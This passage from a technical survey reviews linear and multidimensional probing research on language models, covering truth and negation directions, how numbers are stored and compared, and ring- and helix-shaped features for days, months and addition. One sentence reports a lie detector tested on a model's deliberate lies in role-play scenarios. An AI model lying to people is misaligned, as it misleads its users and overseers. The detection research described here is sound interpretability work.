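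A single shared direction would explain that transfer, but the other measurements don't fit it well. The directions from the two datasets had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2–0.4, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Ranking the same texts along each direction gave top fifths whose overlap (shared texts divided by all texts in either group) was often below 0.2. Two unrelated rankings would give about 0.11.

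The differing angles alone would be weak evidence, because a probe also adjusts for whatever else varies in its training texts. The texts each probe ranked highest are more informative. In Qwen3-32B at layer 48, the top texts for the Reddit direction were long arguments in which rhetorical questions introduce each step. The top texts for the Twitter direction were short, abrupt questions, and the second-ranked text was a paragraph that human annotators had labeled as seeking information. That probe seems to have responded partly to interrogative form. Yao and colleagues conclude that several directions carry different aspects of rhetorical use. This doesn't require a curved or nonlinear code, since "rhetorical question" may be one name for several features.

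### Truth and negation

Truth is a property of declarative sentences. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, limit it to factual statements and don't assign a truth value to "What country is Paris in? France". Within declaratives, a further grammatical variable, polarity, records whether a statement is affirmative or contains a negation such as "not". It combines with truth in four ways:

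| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Paris is in France | Paris is in Australia |
| Negated | Paris is not in Australia | Paris is not in France |

Let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and let m be +1 if the city and country match and −1 if they don't. The statement is true when p·m is +1 and false when it is −1. As with mixed comparisons, a linear probe gets at most 75% of a balanced set right if the activation vector is only the sum of a vector that depends on p and a vector that depends on m. Truth therefore depends on an interaction between p and m, and m itself depends on a relation between two names, such as "Paris" and "France".

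Truth and match are identical on affirmative statements and opposite on negated ones, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish them. Levinstein and Herrmann had already shown that a truth classifier trained by Azaria and Mitchell on affirmative statements did not work on negated ones.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters have a direction for truth itself. They used statements about cities, with and without "not", and 1,980 statements each of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", with numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine written as words. They read the activations at the closing full stop because swapping activations around that position between a true and a false prompt had changed whether the model leaned toward "TRUE" or "FALSE".

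They then plotted the activations along the axes of greatest variation. In the 7B model, the comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the token "eighty" appeared. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions in the "larger" and "smaller" sets, as expected of a direction that tracks whether x exceeds y. Neither set contains a "not", so this reversal is not specific to negation. In the 70B model, both sets separated along a common direction, which tracks truth. In the earlier formula s(a − b), the 13B model's most visible axis represented the sign of a − b, and the 70B model's represented the sign of the whole product.

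The plots show only the largest axes, so they can miss a weaker truth direction. Linear probes trained on both comparison sets correctly classified over 95% of statements such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'" in the 13B and 70B models. Number comparisons have little in common with statements about Spanish vocabulary except that both are true or false.

The causal tests gave less consistent results. Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations for false statements about Spanish words, subtracted it for true ones, and scored the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means the model treats the statement like one with the opposite truth value. In the 13B model, the difference between the average true and average false vectors for city statements, with and without "not", scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for true into false. The same method scored 0.71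 and 0.79 with "larger than" statements alone, but only 0.26 and 0.53 when "smaller than" statements were included. In the 70B model, the two comparison sets together scored 0.66 and 1.03.

A direction fitted to likely and unlikely text, without true or false labels, scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. On the Spanish statements, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability the model gave the text, which may explain that result. These interventions therefore show that the directions affect the answer, but they don't cleanly isolate truth.

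### One direction that ignores polarity and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures on negated statements with a model of the activations at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. They approximate the vector for a statement as

x = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μ is the average for statements of that topic and polarity, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and t_G and t_P are two learned vectors. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both rows of the table. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so only in the affirmative row, and in the negated row it is reversed. Since τ = p·m and p² = 1, the product τp equals m. In these statements, then, t_P can be read as the direction for "the subject and attribute match", which fits Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that models first represent something like close association.

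Projecting activations onto t_G separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. Along t_P, the AUC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, so negation almost perfectly reversed the order. After Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations within each group to isolate differences related to truth, two axes explained over 60% of the remaining variance and nearly coincided with t_G and t_P. Adding "and" statements, "or" statements and German translations did not produce a third large axis. The researchers found similar pairs of directions in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 models. In the raw activations, however, the two axes accounted for only about 10% of the variance. Probes could also still separate true from false statements about cities after the researchers removed both directions, so some truth information lay outside them. Such a probe did not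 transfer to other topics.

The lengths of t_G and t_P predict whether a probe trained only on affirmative statements will work on negated ones. The difference between true and false affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, and the difference for negated statements points along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the dot product of t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P is |t_G|² − |t_P|². The probe therefore works on negated statements if t_G is longer, is at chance if the lengths are equal, and gives reversed answers if t_P is longer.

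One dot product is enough to read truth, using a vector w with wᵀt_G > 0 and wᵀt_P = 0. Bürger and colleagues' lie detector uses t_G and a separate direction for polarity, because affirmative and negated statements needed slightly different thresholds. But a weighted sum of two dot products is itself a dot product, so the detector is still a linear probe. It classified statements on unseen topics with 93.9% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for logistic regression. On the model's clear lies and truthful replies in role-play scenarios, it reached 93.8%, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

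### How the picture changes with layer and model

Bürger and colleagues studied a single layer, but Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the measurement across all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. Its AUC on negated statements was about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but in the middle layers it worked on both kinds.

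The lengths of the two directions explain this. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G about 0.1. If these shares stand in for squared lengths, the prediction for negated statements is 0.1 − 0.38 = −0.28, a clear reversal. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had chosen, both shares were about 0.33, so the prediction is about zero. In deeper layers, t_P decayed and t_G dominated. Poulis and colleagues therefore describe the two-dimensional subspace as a stage in the computation rather than a general property of how models represent truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the axes for statements about cities with and without "not" were opposed in early layers, then orthogonal, and finally aligned.

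This complicates the finding that more capable models have more consistent truth directions. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success and used one layer per model, the one that best separated true from false statements. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12. If the two directions had equal length there, the AUC would be near 0.5, and small differences between topics would determine how many counted as successes. A smaller model that failed at the chosen layer might have succeeded at a later one. The ranking of models could still be right, but the test doesn't distinguish the effect of capability from that of the depth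 at which truth and match become distinct.

Work on newer models supports the general direction. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted Bürger's method to Qwen3-32B at layer 49, and t_G reached an AUC of 1.0 on affirmative and negated statements separately. The paper then froze t_G and applied it inside 15 models, where it separated held-out true and false statements with AUCs of 0.94 to 1.00. Polarity has a direction too. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that linear probes in the middle layers of multilingual models classified polarity with perfect accuracy, and that a probe trained in one language usually worked in the others. An intervention also flipped the model's output in 30 of 44 Chinese examples that expressed negation through a negative prefix or an antonym, which suggests that the models store something more abstract than the presence of a word for "not".

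A truth direction found with one sentence form may not carry over to another. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes. For simple facts, the new directions were almost at right angles to those found without the question. A control that kept the final punctuation the same gave consistent results in the layers where truth directions emerge. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) finds that adding context changes both the direction and the length of the vector between false and true statements, and that relevant context generally changes this vector more than irrelevant context.

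Truth directions are weaker for harder statements. On statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, a probe trained on that task reached an AUC of only 0.82, and one trained on lists of two cities reached 0.57. Poulis and colleagues probed only the last token, so they can't rule out that the model represents the answer nonlinearly or spreads it over several tokens.

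The plane of t_G and t_P doesn't meet the definition of a multidimensional feature, because it splits into two yes-or-no features, truth and match, that vary independently on a balanced dataset. A second dimension is necessary to describe the activations around layer 12, but not to read truth from them. Earlier layers are less clear. The small share of variance along t_G at layer 7 could mean that the model has already weakly combined polarity and match, or it could be noise in the fit. If a linear probe trained on both polarities at that layer clearly beat the 75% ceiling on new statements, that would show the model has combined them.

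## What probes find about the size and order of numbers

A dot product can read "a is larger than b" from an activation vector if the model writes a and b along separate axes, so whether this works depends on how the model stores a single number. The model could store 580 in at least four ways: as a point on an evenly spaced line, as a point on a logarithmic scale, as the separate digits 5, 8 and 0, or as a string of characters, which would put it closer to "680" than to "579". Researchers have found good evidence for all of these except the evenly spaced line.

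### How a model stores one number

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained linear probes on LLaMA-2 and Mistral models as they read addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits. The probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number, in which doubling a number adds 1, because the raw values vary too widely for a stable regression. The predictions correlated closely with the true logarithms at every layer, but fewer than half were within 1% of the true number at any layer. Small neural networks used as probes did no better. When the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations in six consecutive middle layers of Mistral-7B, the model gave a larger sum 73% of the time. The direction therefore affects the output, though the test counted any increase in the sum.

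Zhu and colleagues chose the logarithm themselves, so their result doesn't show which scale the models use. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured the spacing between groups of numbers around successive powers of ten, along the axis on which the activations varied most. Each gap would be ten times the one before if the scale were linear, and the same size if it were logarithmic. In six models, the fitted factor by which the gaps grew was between 0.54 and 1.33, which is close to logarithmic, although in Llama-3.1-8B the axis did not keep the numbers in order. A method trained to predict the raw values gave factors from 1.15 to 14.87, so a supervised probe can partly hide the compression.

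Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's representations of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. At the best layers, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83–88% of the variation in distance, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14–32%. A logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range, which may be why linear probes for plain values often look successful. Cacioli adds that any smooth compression of large numbers would fit about as well as a logarithm.

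A coarse scale cannot explain exact arithmetic. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) trained a separate probe for each decimal digit. Each probe reads its digit as a position on a circle, which takes two dimensions. Together the probes recovered every digit of a held-out number about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A single circular probe for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time. They also asked Llama to compare numbers that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It made mistakes on 6% of pairs that differ in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If the model had compared noisy positions on a line, mistakes should have been most common for pairs that differ in the units.

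Other probes recover exact values by fitting sine waves. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, used one to identify the numbers 0 to 999 from their input vectors, before any layer had processed them. It was nearly perfect on most of the models they tried, though not on OLMo 2 32B, and it beat probes that predicted the value or its logarithm with one dot product. The sine-wave probe scores each of the 1,000 candidates with its own dot product with the input vector, then predicts the candidate with the highest score. "This number is 580" can therefore have a direction even if no single direction gives the exact size of every number.

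Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, found signs of the string code by asking six models to rate how similar two numbers are. They compared the ratings with the logarithmic distance between the numbers and with the edit distance, the number of characters one must change to turn one string into the other. Logarithmic distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone 21%, and both together 73%. Writing the numbers as int(…) or str(…), programming notation for a number or a string, changed how much each distance contributed, but both still contributed.

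The mixture can cause errors. In one test, models had to choose between test tubes with 685 and 791 parts per million of a compound when the target was 785. Llama-3.1-8B chose the tube with the similar-looking number, here 685, in 37% of such questions, and in 47% when the numbers had five digits. For GPT-4o the rates were 0.02% and 0.41%.

### Comparing numbers in different notations

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models of seven to eight billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", where comparing the strings helps little. The numbers in each pair had the same number of digits, from two to nine, and one was in scientific notation. The models compared numbers in the same notation perfectly, so their difficulty with these pairs came from mixing notations.

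Yuchi and colleagues first trained regression probes on the last token of each number to predict its base-2 logarithm. In Mistral-7B, the probe's median relative error was about 2.3% on these synthetic questions and 19.06% on numbers in scientific papers. Its predictions explained over 99.8% of the variation in the logarithms for the synthetic questions but only 51% for the papers. The researchers suggest that numbers in papers play many roles and that the model may store them in different subspaces.

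Probes transferred poorly between notations, even within the synthetic data. A probe trained on ordinary decimals explained 56% of the variation for scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation explained 34% for decimals. A probe trained on both read both well, but this doesn't establish that the model has one shared axis for size. For example, the model could write the logarithm of a decimal along u = (1, 0) and that of a number in scientific notation along v = (0, 1). The probe w = (1, 1) would then read both perfectly, while a probe trained only on decimals could learn (1, 0) and read nothing from numbers in scientific notation.

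Something similar happens with text and images. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, found small subspaces of Gemma4-12B in which swapping the coordinates swaps the model's answer to a sum. Subspaces found using sums in one format, text or images, kept on average only 53% of their effect on the same sums in the other. One rotation and rescaling raised this to 91%. Nobody has reported that test for decimal and scientific notation, where it would show whether the two share a geometry without sharing directions.

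Yuchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to compare two numbers using the model's activations at the last token of the question, after it had read both numbers. The classifiers were right 93.5–98.9% of the time. When asked the same kind of question with one worked example, the models themselves were right only 50–70% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,600 test pairs and the results of later fine-tuning.

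| Model | Answer after one example | Linear probe | Answer after fine-tuning | Answer after fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
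| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

### Why two separate readings fail for close numbers

One way to compare a and b is to read both sizes with the regression probe and pick the larger reading. This worked well when the numbers were far apart, but accuracy began to fall once they differed by less than a factor of two. When they differed by less than about 15%, accuracy was no better than chance.

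Comparing the two readings gives the right order only if the error in their difference is smaller than the gap between the numbers. On the base-2 logarithmic scale, 570 and 580 are 0.025 apart, and a 2.3% error is 0.033, so a typical error on one number is larger than the gap. Numbers that differ by a factor of two are 1 apart, which should be safe when errors are near 2.3%, but that figure is the median for the best layer of one model, and half the errors are larger. The logarithms of numbers with two to nine digits have a standard deviation of about 7.7, so a probe that explains 99.8% of their variation can still have a root-mean-square error of 0.34. With two independent errors of that size, the difference is typically off by 0.48.

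Yuchi and colleagues also trained a regression probe at the last token to predict log₂(a/b) directly. It was more accurate than the two separate readings for every model and at every ratio. This makes sense because log₂(a/b) equals log₂ a − log₂ b, so training can set the direct probe's weights to cancel errors common to both numbers. The direct probe's target also covers a much narrower range. Separating 570 from 580 barely improves a probe for sizes between 10 and a billion, but such differences matter more when predicting the ratio.

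The classifier for order did even better in four of the seven models, especially on close pairs, and in the other three it behaved much like the ratio probe. Yuchi and colleagues presume that the four models make the comparison the question asks for. That would let the models use the exact digits, which the size probes mostly miss.

### What the gap between probes and answers means

The gap between the models' 50–70% accuracy and the classifiers' 93.5–98.9% is smaller than it looks, because the classifiers trained on 8,000 labelled pairs while each model saw one example. Llama-2-7B always chose the number in the same position as the example's correct answer, and switched positions when the researchers reversed the example. All the models improved with up to five examples, although the small ones stayed near chance on the closest pairs. GPT-4.1 reached 94% with a single example, but Yuchi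 and colleagues couldn't probe it because its activations are not public.

Accuracy in Cacioli's tests also depended heavily on the prompt. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored exactly 50% when asked to pick the larger of two ordinary numbers labelled A and B, because it favoured one position, but it scored over 97% on other prompts that compared ordinary numbers.

Fine-tuning on the same 8,000 pairs raised the average accuracy of the answers from 57.3% to 91.6%. Repeating the fine-tuning with an added penalty for errors made by an order probe at 90% of the model's depth raised the average by another 3.22 points, to 94.8%. The penalty pushes the model to make the order linearly readable at that depth. It removed more than two thirds of the remaining errors in Mistral-7B and the two Qwen-based models, but Llama-2-7B improved by only the equivalent of two more correct answers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct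 got slightly worse.

Yuchi and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that better internal representations cause better answers. It does show that training a linear signal for order can help, but not that the original models used such a signal to answer, because the extra penalty also changes earlier layers and the researchers did not alter the representation while a model was running. They acknowledge this limitation, along with their reliance on one synthetic question template, positive exponents and small models.

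In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) changed activations while models answered questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They found a direction that predicts a person's birth year and added it to the activation at the last token of the second name. In Llama 3 8B and two other models, this changed the answer much more often than adding a random direction did. However, they counted any change of answer, whether or not it was the change the shifted year implied.

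In other tasks too, probes can find the correct answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that a sine-wave probe at some layer found the correct result for 26% of the multiplications that a model got wrong. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), seven models counted the items in lists. On the questions they got wrong, a linear probe on the last layer gave the true count 85–96% of the time, while always guessing the most common count would have been right 11–26% of the time. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports that the wrong answer settles late, at 85–93% of the depth of the failing models.

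One explanation is that a model can encode a number along directions that its final matrix doesn't read. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) attributes counting errors to such a mismatch. Juan and colleagues show that these directions can still be useful. Gemma4-12B writes its answers one digit at a time, and part of its code for a number barely affects the digit it is about to write. When they swapped that part between two numbers with the same first digit, the first digit stayed the same and the second changed to match the other number in 77.6% of cases. A probe may therefore detect information that the model uses only later or never uses.

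### Size first, order later

In the models Yuchi and colleagues studied, probes could read the size of a number accurately only after several layers, and the order of two numbers only in later layers still. In the higher layers, the order probes exceeded 95% accuracy. Models with higher average probe accuracy over the first three layers also tended to answer better, but this correlation is weak evidence because there were only seven models, and some of them mostly chose the same position as their answer.

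Interventions give a similar timeline. El-Shangiti and colleagues could change answers only by intervening in roughly the first half of the layers. Cacioli shifted activations along a direction for size and found a small effect at layer 5 of Llama, about four times that of a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was barely larger than a random direction's. For addition in Mistral-7B, Zhu and colleagues found that replacing activations at the number tokens affected the answer before layer 14, and that after layer 20 only replacing those at the last token did. These results fit a model that estimates each number's size, combines the sizes, and writes the result along a direction at the last token.

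This result would also fit a model that only copies both sizes to the last token, with the probe doing the subtraction. Zhu and colleagues could read each number's value at every later token, even where replacing the activation had almost no effect on the answer. The classifiers' advantage on close pairs is evidence against copying alone, but it isn't decisive, because classifier training puts extra weight on pairs near the boundary. A balanced set of "larger" and "smaller" questions would settle this, because a probe for the correct answer could then beat the 75% ceiling only if the model had already combined the wording with the numbers.

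Marjieh and colleagues trained a linear probe on layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the similarity question, to predict the logarithmic distance between two numbers, which they define as 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. If the two numbers are drawn evenly from a range starting at zero, this distance has a variance of 1/12. The best score computed from one number alone explains a variance of 1/54, so the best sum of two such scores, one for each number, explains 1/27, or 4/9 of the total. Such a sum therefore can't correlate with the distance at more than 2/3. The probe's correlation on all pairs up to 500 was 0.917, so by that layer the model had combined the two numbers in a form that a single direction can capture.

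## Circles and other features that need several dimensions

Besides the digit circles that Levy and Geva probed, researchers have found rings and curves for weekdays, months, years and colours. Most of these features depend on a single word or phrase, so they are not interaction features. They are relevant to the separate question of how a model stores a feature at a given layer. They also matter for relations between tokens, because a model may use these shapes to combine two words, as in "two days from Monday".

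### When a plane counts as one feature

Any two features together span a plane, so finding a plane doesn't show that a model has a two-dimensional feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that treats a feature as a function assigning a list of coordinates to every text where the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits the coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions.

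Under one condition, a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Engels and colleagues call such a feature separable and give the latitude and longitude of place names as an example. Under the other condition, the points divide into two groups that don't overlap, and b is constant in one group, so that group has fewer dimensions. They call such a feature a mixture, and their example is "breed of dog" with a separate axis for each breed, since only one breed is active at a time. If no rotation and shift meets either condition, the feature is irreducible. The plane of truth and match from Bürger and colleagues is reducible because it is separable.

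Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the two conditions with scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the coordinates a and b over all rotations. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one coordinate reveals about the other. Despite the index's name, a high value means the feature is hard to separate. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around some line. The band extends on each side by a tenth of the points' typical (root-mean-square) distance from that line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

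Suppose the seven weekdays are equally common and evenly spaced on a circle. At most rotations, each day has a different horizontal position, so the horizontal position determines the vertical one, and the mutual information between them is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. It is lowest when the horizontal axis runs through one of the days, say Monday. Tuesday and Sunday then share a horizontal position, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. The horizontal position still narrows the day down to at most two, and the mutual information is 1.95 bits, compared with zero for independent coordinates.

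A narrow band can cover at most two of these seven days, so the mixture index is 29%. Three dog breeds at the corners of a triangle would have an index of 67%. In tests on artificial data, the researchers took an index of 64% as a sign of a mixture and 18% as a sign of no mixture.

Read literally, the original definition classifies seven exact points, one for each day of the week, as a mixture, because a line through Tuesday and Sunday contains two of them and misses the other five. The softer scores do not classify them this way. It still matters whether a model ever uses the space between these points, and later work has tested this.

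### Searching a sparse autoencoder for circles

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for irreducible features. An autoencoder could represent a circle with two dictionary directions, but it would need both for almost every point, and training penalizes using many directions at once. Learning many directions around the circle incurs a smaller penalty, because a single nearby one can approximate each point. With twelve evenly spaced directions, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.87. A circle should therefore show up as a cluster of similar dictionary directions.

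The researchers began the search by computing the cosine similarity between all pairs of directions. They linked the pairs whose similarity met a threshold and treated each connected group as a cluster. They also used spectral clustering, a standard alternative. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activation vectors from that cluster's directions alone, skipping tokens for which none of them was active. Finally, they found the axes along which the rebuilt vectors varied most and inspected or scored the planes that these axes span.

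In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, this method produced rings of weekdays, months and twentieth-century years, each in the right order. Mistral 7B had rings for weekdays and months. The rings usually appeared on the second and third axes, while the first tracked how strongly the feature was active. The ring was wider when the feature was more active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

For each of 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, the researchers averaged the two indices over up to four planes, then ranked the clusters by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index. The weekday cluster came 9th, the month cluster 28th and the year cluster 15th. Under another way of combining the indices, they came 8th, 105th and 12th. The researchers had already picked out these three clusters by eye, so the ranks are evidence that the score agrees with them on three known cases, but not that the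 clusters ranked higher are also meaningful.

Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few interpretable examples. There may be few to find, most may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or the researchers may have failed to recognize some. They acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and that the scores measure degrees of reducibility, which is partly a matter of judgment.

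Two-dimensional plots can also make the rings look simpler than they are. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots the weekday and month clusters from Mistral 7B in three dimensions and shows that the loops also bend along the third axis.

### Do models use the rings for calendar arithmetic?

To test whether models use these rings, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". These are modular arithmetic problems, because counting starts again after seven days or twelve months.

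| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the rings but does no better than guessing, which would give about 7 and 12 correct answers. So a ring in the activations doesn't guarantee that the model can calculate with it.

For the two larger models, the researchers trained a circular probe on the activation vector x at the weekday or month token. They first projected x onto the five directions along which the activations varied most, which form the rows of a matrix W. They then fitted a matrix P so that PWx was as close as possible to circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)), where α is the number of the day. For months, they used 12 instead of 7.

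Their intervention replaced the day with another day, α′. Written out in full, the new activation vector is

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWx̄)

Here x̄ is the average activation vector over all the prompts, and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which turns a position in the plane back into a vector. The formula replaces the average's position in the plane with the position of the new day. It discards everything else about the original activation, so the new vector differs from the average only in its position in the plane.

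In the early layers, moving the point on the ring to a new day changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about that day. It usually worked better than copying all five axes from that prompt. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token. In Mistral, moving the point to positions inside and outside the ring showed that the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

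At layer 8 of Mistral, a ring from the autoencoder worked nearly as well as one fitted to the task. The measure is the score of the old answer minus that of the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. The fitted ring gave −2.58 and the autoencoder's ring −2.01. When the same rings were applied at layer 6, the fitted one had almost no effect (0.03), while the autoencoder's still gave −2.32. The autoencoder seems to have found a plane that is stable across layers.

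These interventions show that later layers use the position on the ring to identify the day in the prompt, but not how the model adds two days to it. The model could rotate the point by two sevenths of a turn, but other methods would also work.

### Helical codes for numbers

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that models also use circles to add ordinary numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In each model, the activation vector for a number *a* fits a combination of nine quantities, which are *a* itself and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this code a generalized helix, because a point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix.

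The number 37 is at 252° on the circle with period 10, which corresponds to its last digit, 7. Its position on the circle with period 2 shows that it is odd, and it is at 133.2° on the circle with period 100. The linear part gives its rough size.

To test the code, the researchers gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation vector for that number with a fitted vector for the right one. They measured how much this raised the right answer's score, and compared the helix with other fits. The table gives GPT-J's results at the best layer.

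| Replacement | a + b | a × 1.5 | a divided by 5, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation vector | 8.34 | 7.86 | 5.48 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 5.16 | 4.55 |
| Circles without the straight part | 6.83 | 4.85 | 4.25 |
| The nine axes of greatest variation | 6.13 | 6.65 | 5.24 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 4.84 | 4.55 |

The helix captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition. For the other two tasks it does worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size, so the model probably stores something about numbers that the helix leaves out. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, which suggests that the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the helix's success.

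A model can add numbers in this code by adding angles. In 37 + 48, the last digits sit at 252° and 288°, which add up to 540°. That is the same position as 180°, which stands for 5. On the circle with period 100, 133.2° + 172.8° = 306°, which stands for 85. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

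Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles. They suspect that the model uses the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which requires multiplying coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. They also think that models use circles because the linear part is too noisy for exact sums.

### Weekday sums through ordinary addition

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B also uses the number code for calendar questions. To answer "What month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating the ring of months.

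The MLP at layer 18 does most of the adding, at the last token. A circular probe couldn't reliably find a ring for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25. Copying the relevant part of the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a month question tended to make the model answer "February". Copying into month questions worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own. Copying from a month question into an addition problem made the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never made it output a month.

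The researchers traced the sum to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Each neuron in this model multiplies two readings of the activation vector. On the calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 multiply a reading from the month, day or hour by one from the number to add, which is the kind of product used in the trigonometric identity.

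This changes how to interpret the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues altered the ring at the weekday or month token, where it identifies the day or month, which is consistent with a model that later converts the month to a number and adds. The evidence is limited to one model and to counting forwards, and the paper doesn't explain how the model turns 14 into February. For this model, though, the shape of the stored concept doesn't reveal how the model calculates with it.

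### A circle can be linear

Engels and colleagues first titled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Olah replied in Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates* that the original linear representation hypothesis had combined two separate claims, that each feature has one dimension and that features add together and grow stronger by scaling. Olah proposed reserving "linear" for the second claim.

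A ring can be linear in the sense that distance from the origin represents the strength of a value. Moving outward through the point for "Tuesday", for example, gives a stronger "Tuesday", while moving to a different day changes the angle. Olah describes such a feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features.

In a flat ring, the dot product with Tuesday's direction depends on both the day and its strength. Tuesday at strength 1 gives 1, but Monday at strength 2 gives 2 × 0.623 ≈ 1.25. The cone that Engels and colleagues found can avoid this problem. If strength has its own axis, the day at angle θ with strength r is r(cos θ, sin θ, 1), with Tuesday at θ = 0. The probe (1, 0, −0.8) then gives 0.2r for Tuesday, about −0.18r for Monday and Wednesday, and lower values for the other days, so a threshold of zero separates Tuesday from the other days at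 any strength.

Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction. They write that their features are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, but not in the sense that the subspace is one-dimensional. They dispute only the claim about one dimension, and changed the paper's title to match. They also say it is still unclear whether their multidimensional version of the hypothesis best describes what models do.

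A set of one-dimensional features could describe the same plane as a multidimensional feature, so the choice between the two descriptions can seem like a matter of convention. Olah suggested that continuity would favour the multidimensional description. For example, if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of a real continuum.

### Seven points or a continuous ring?

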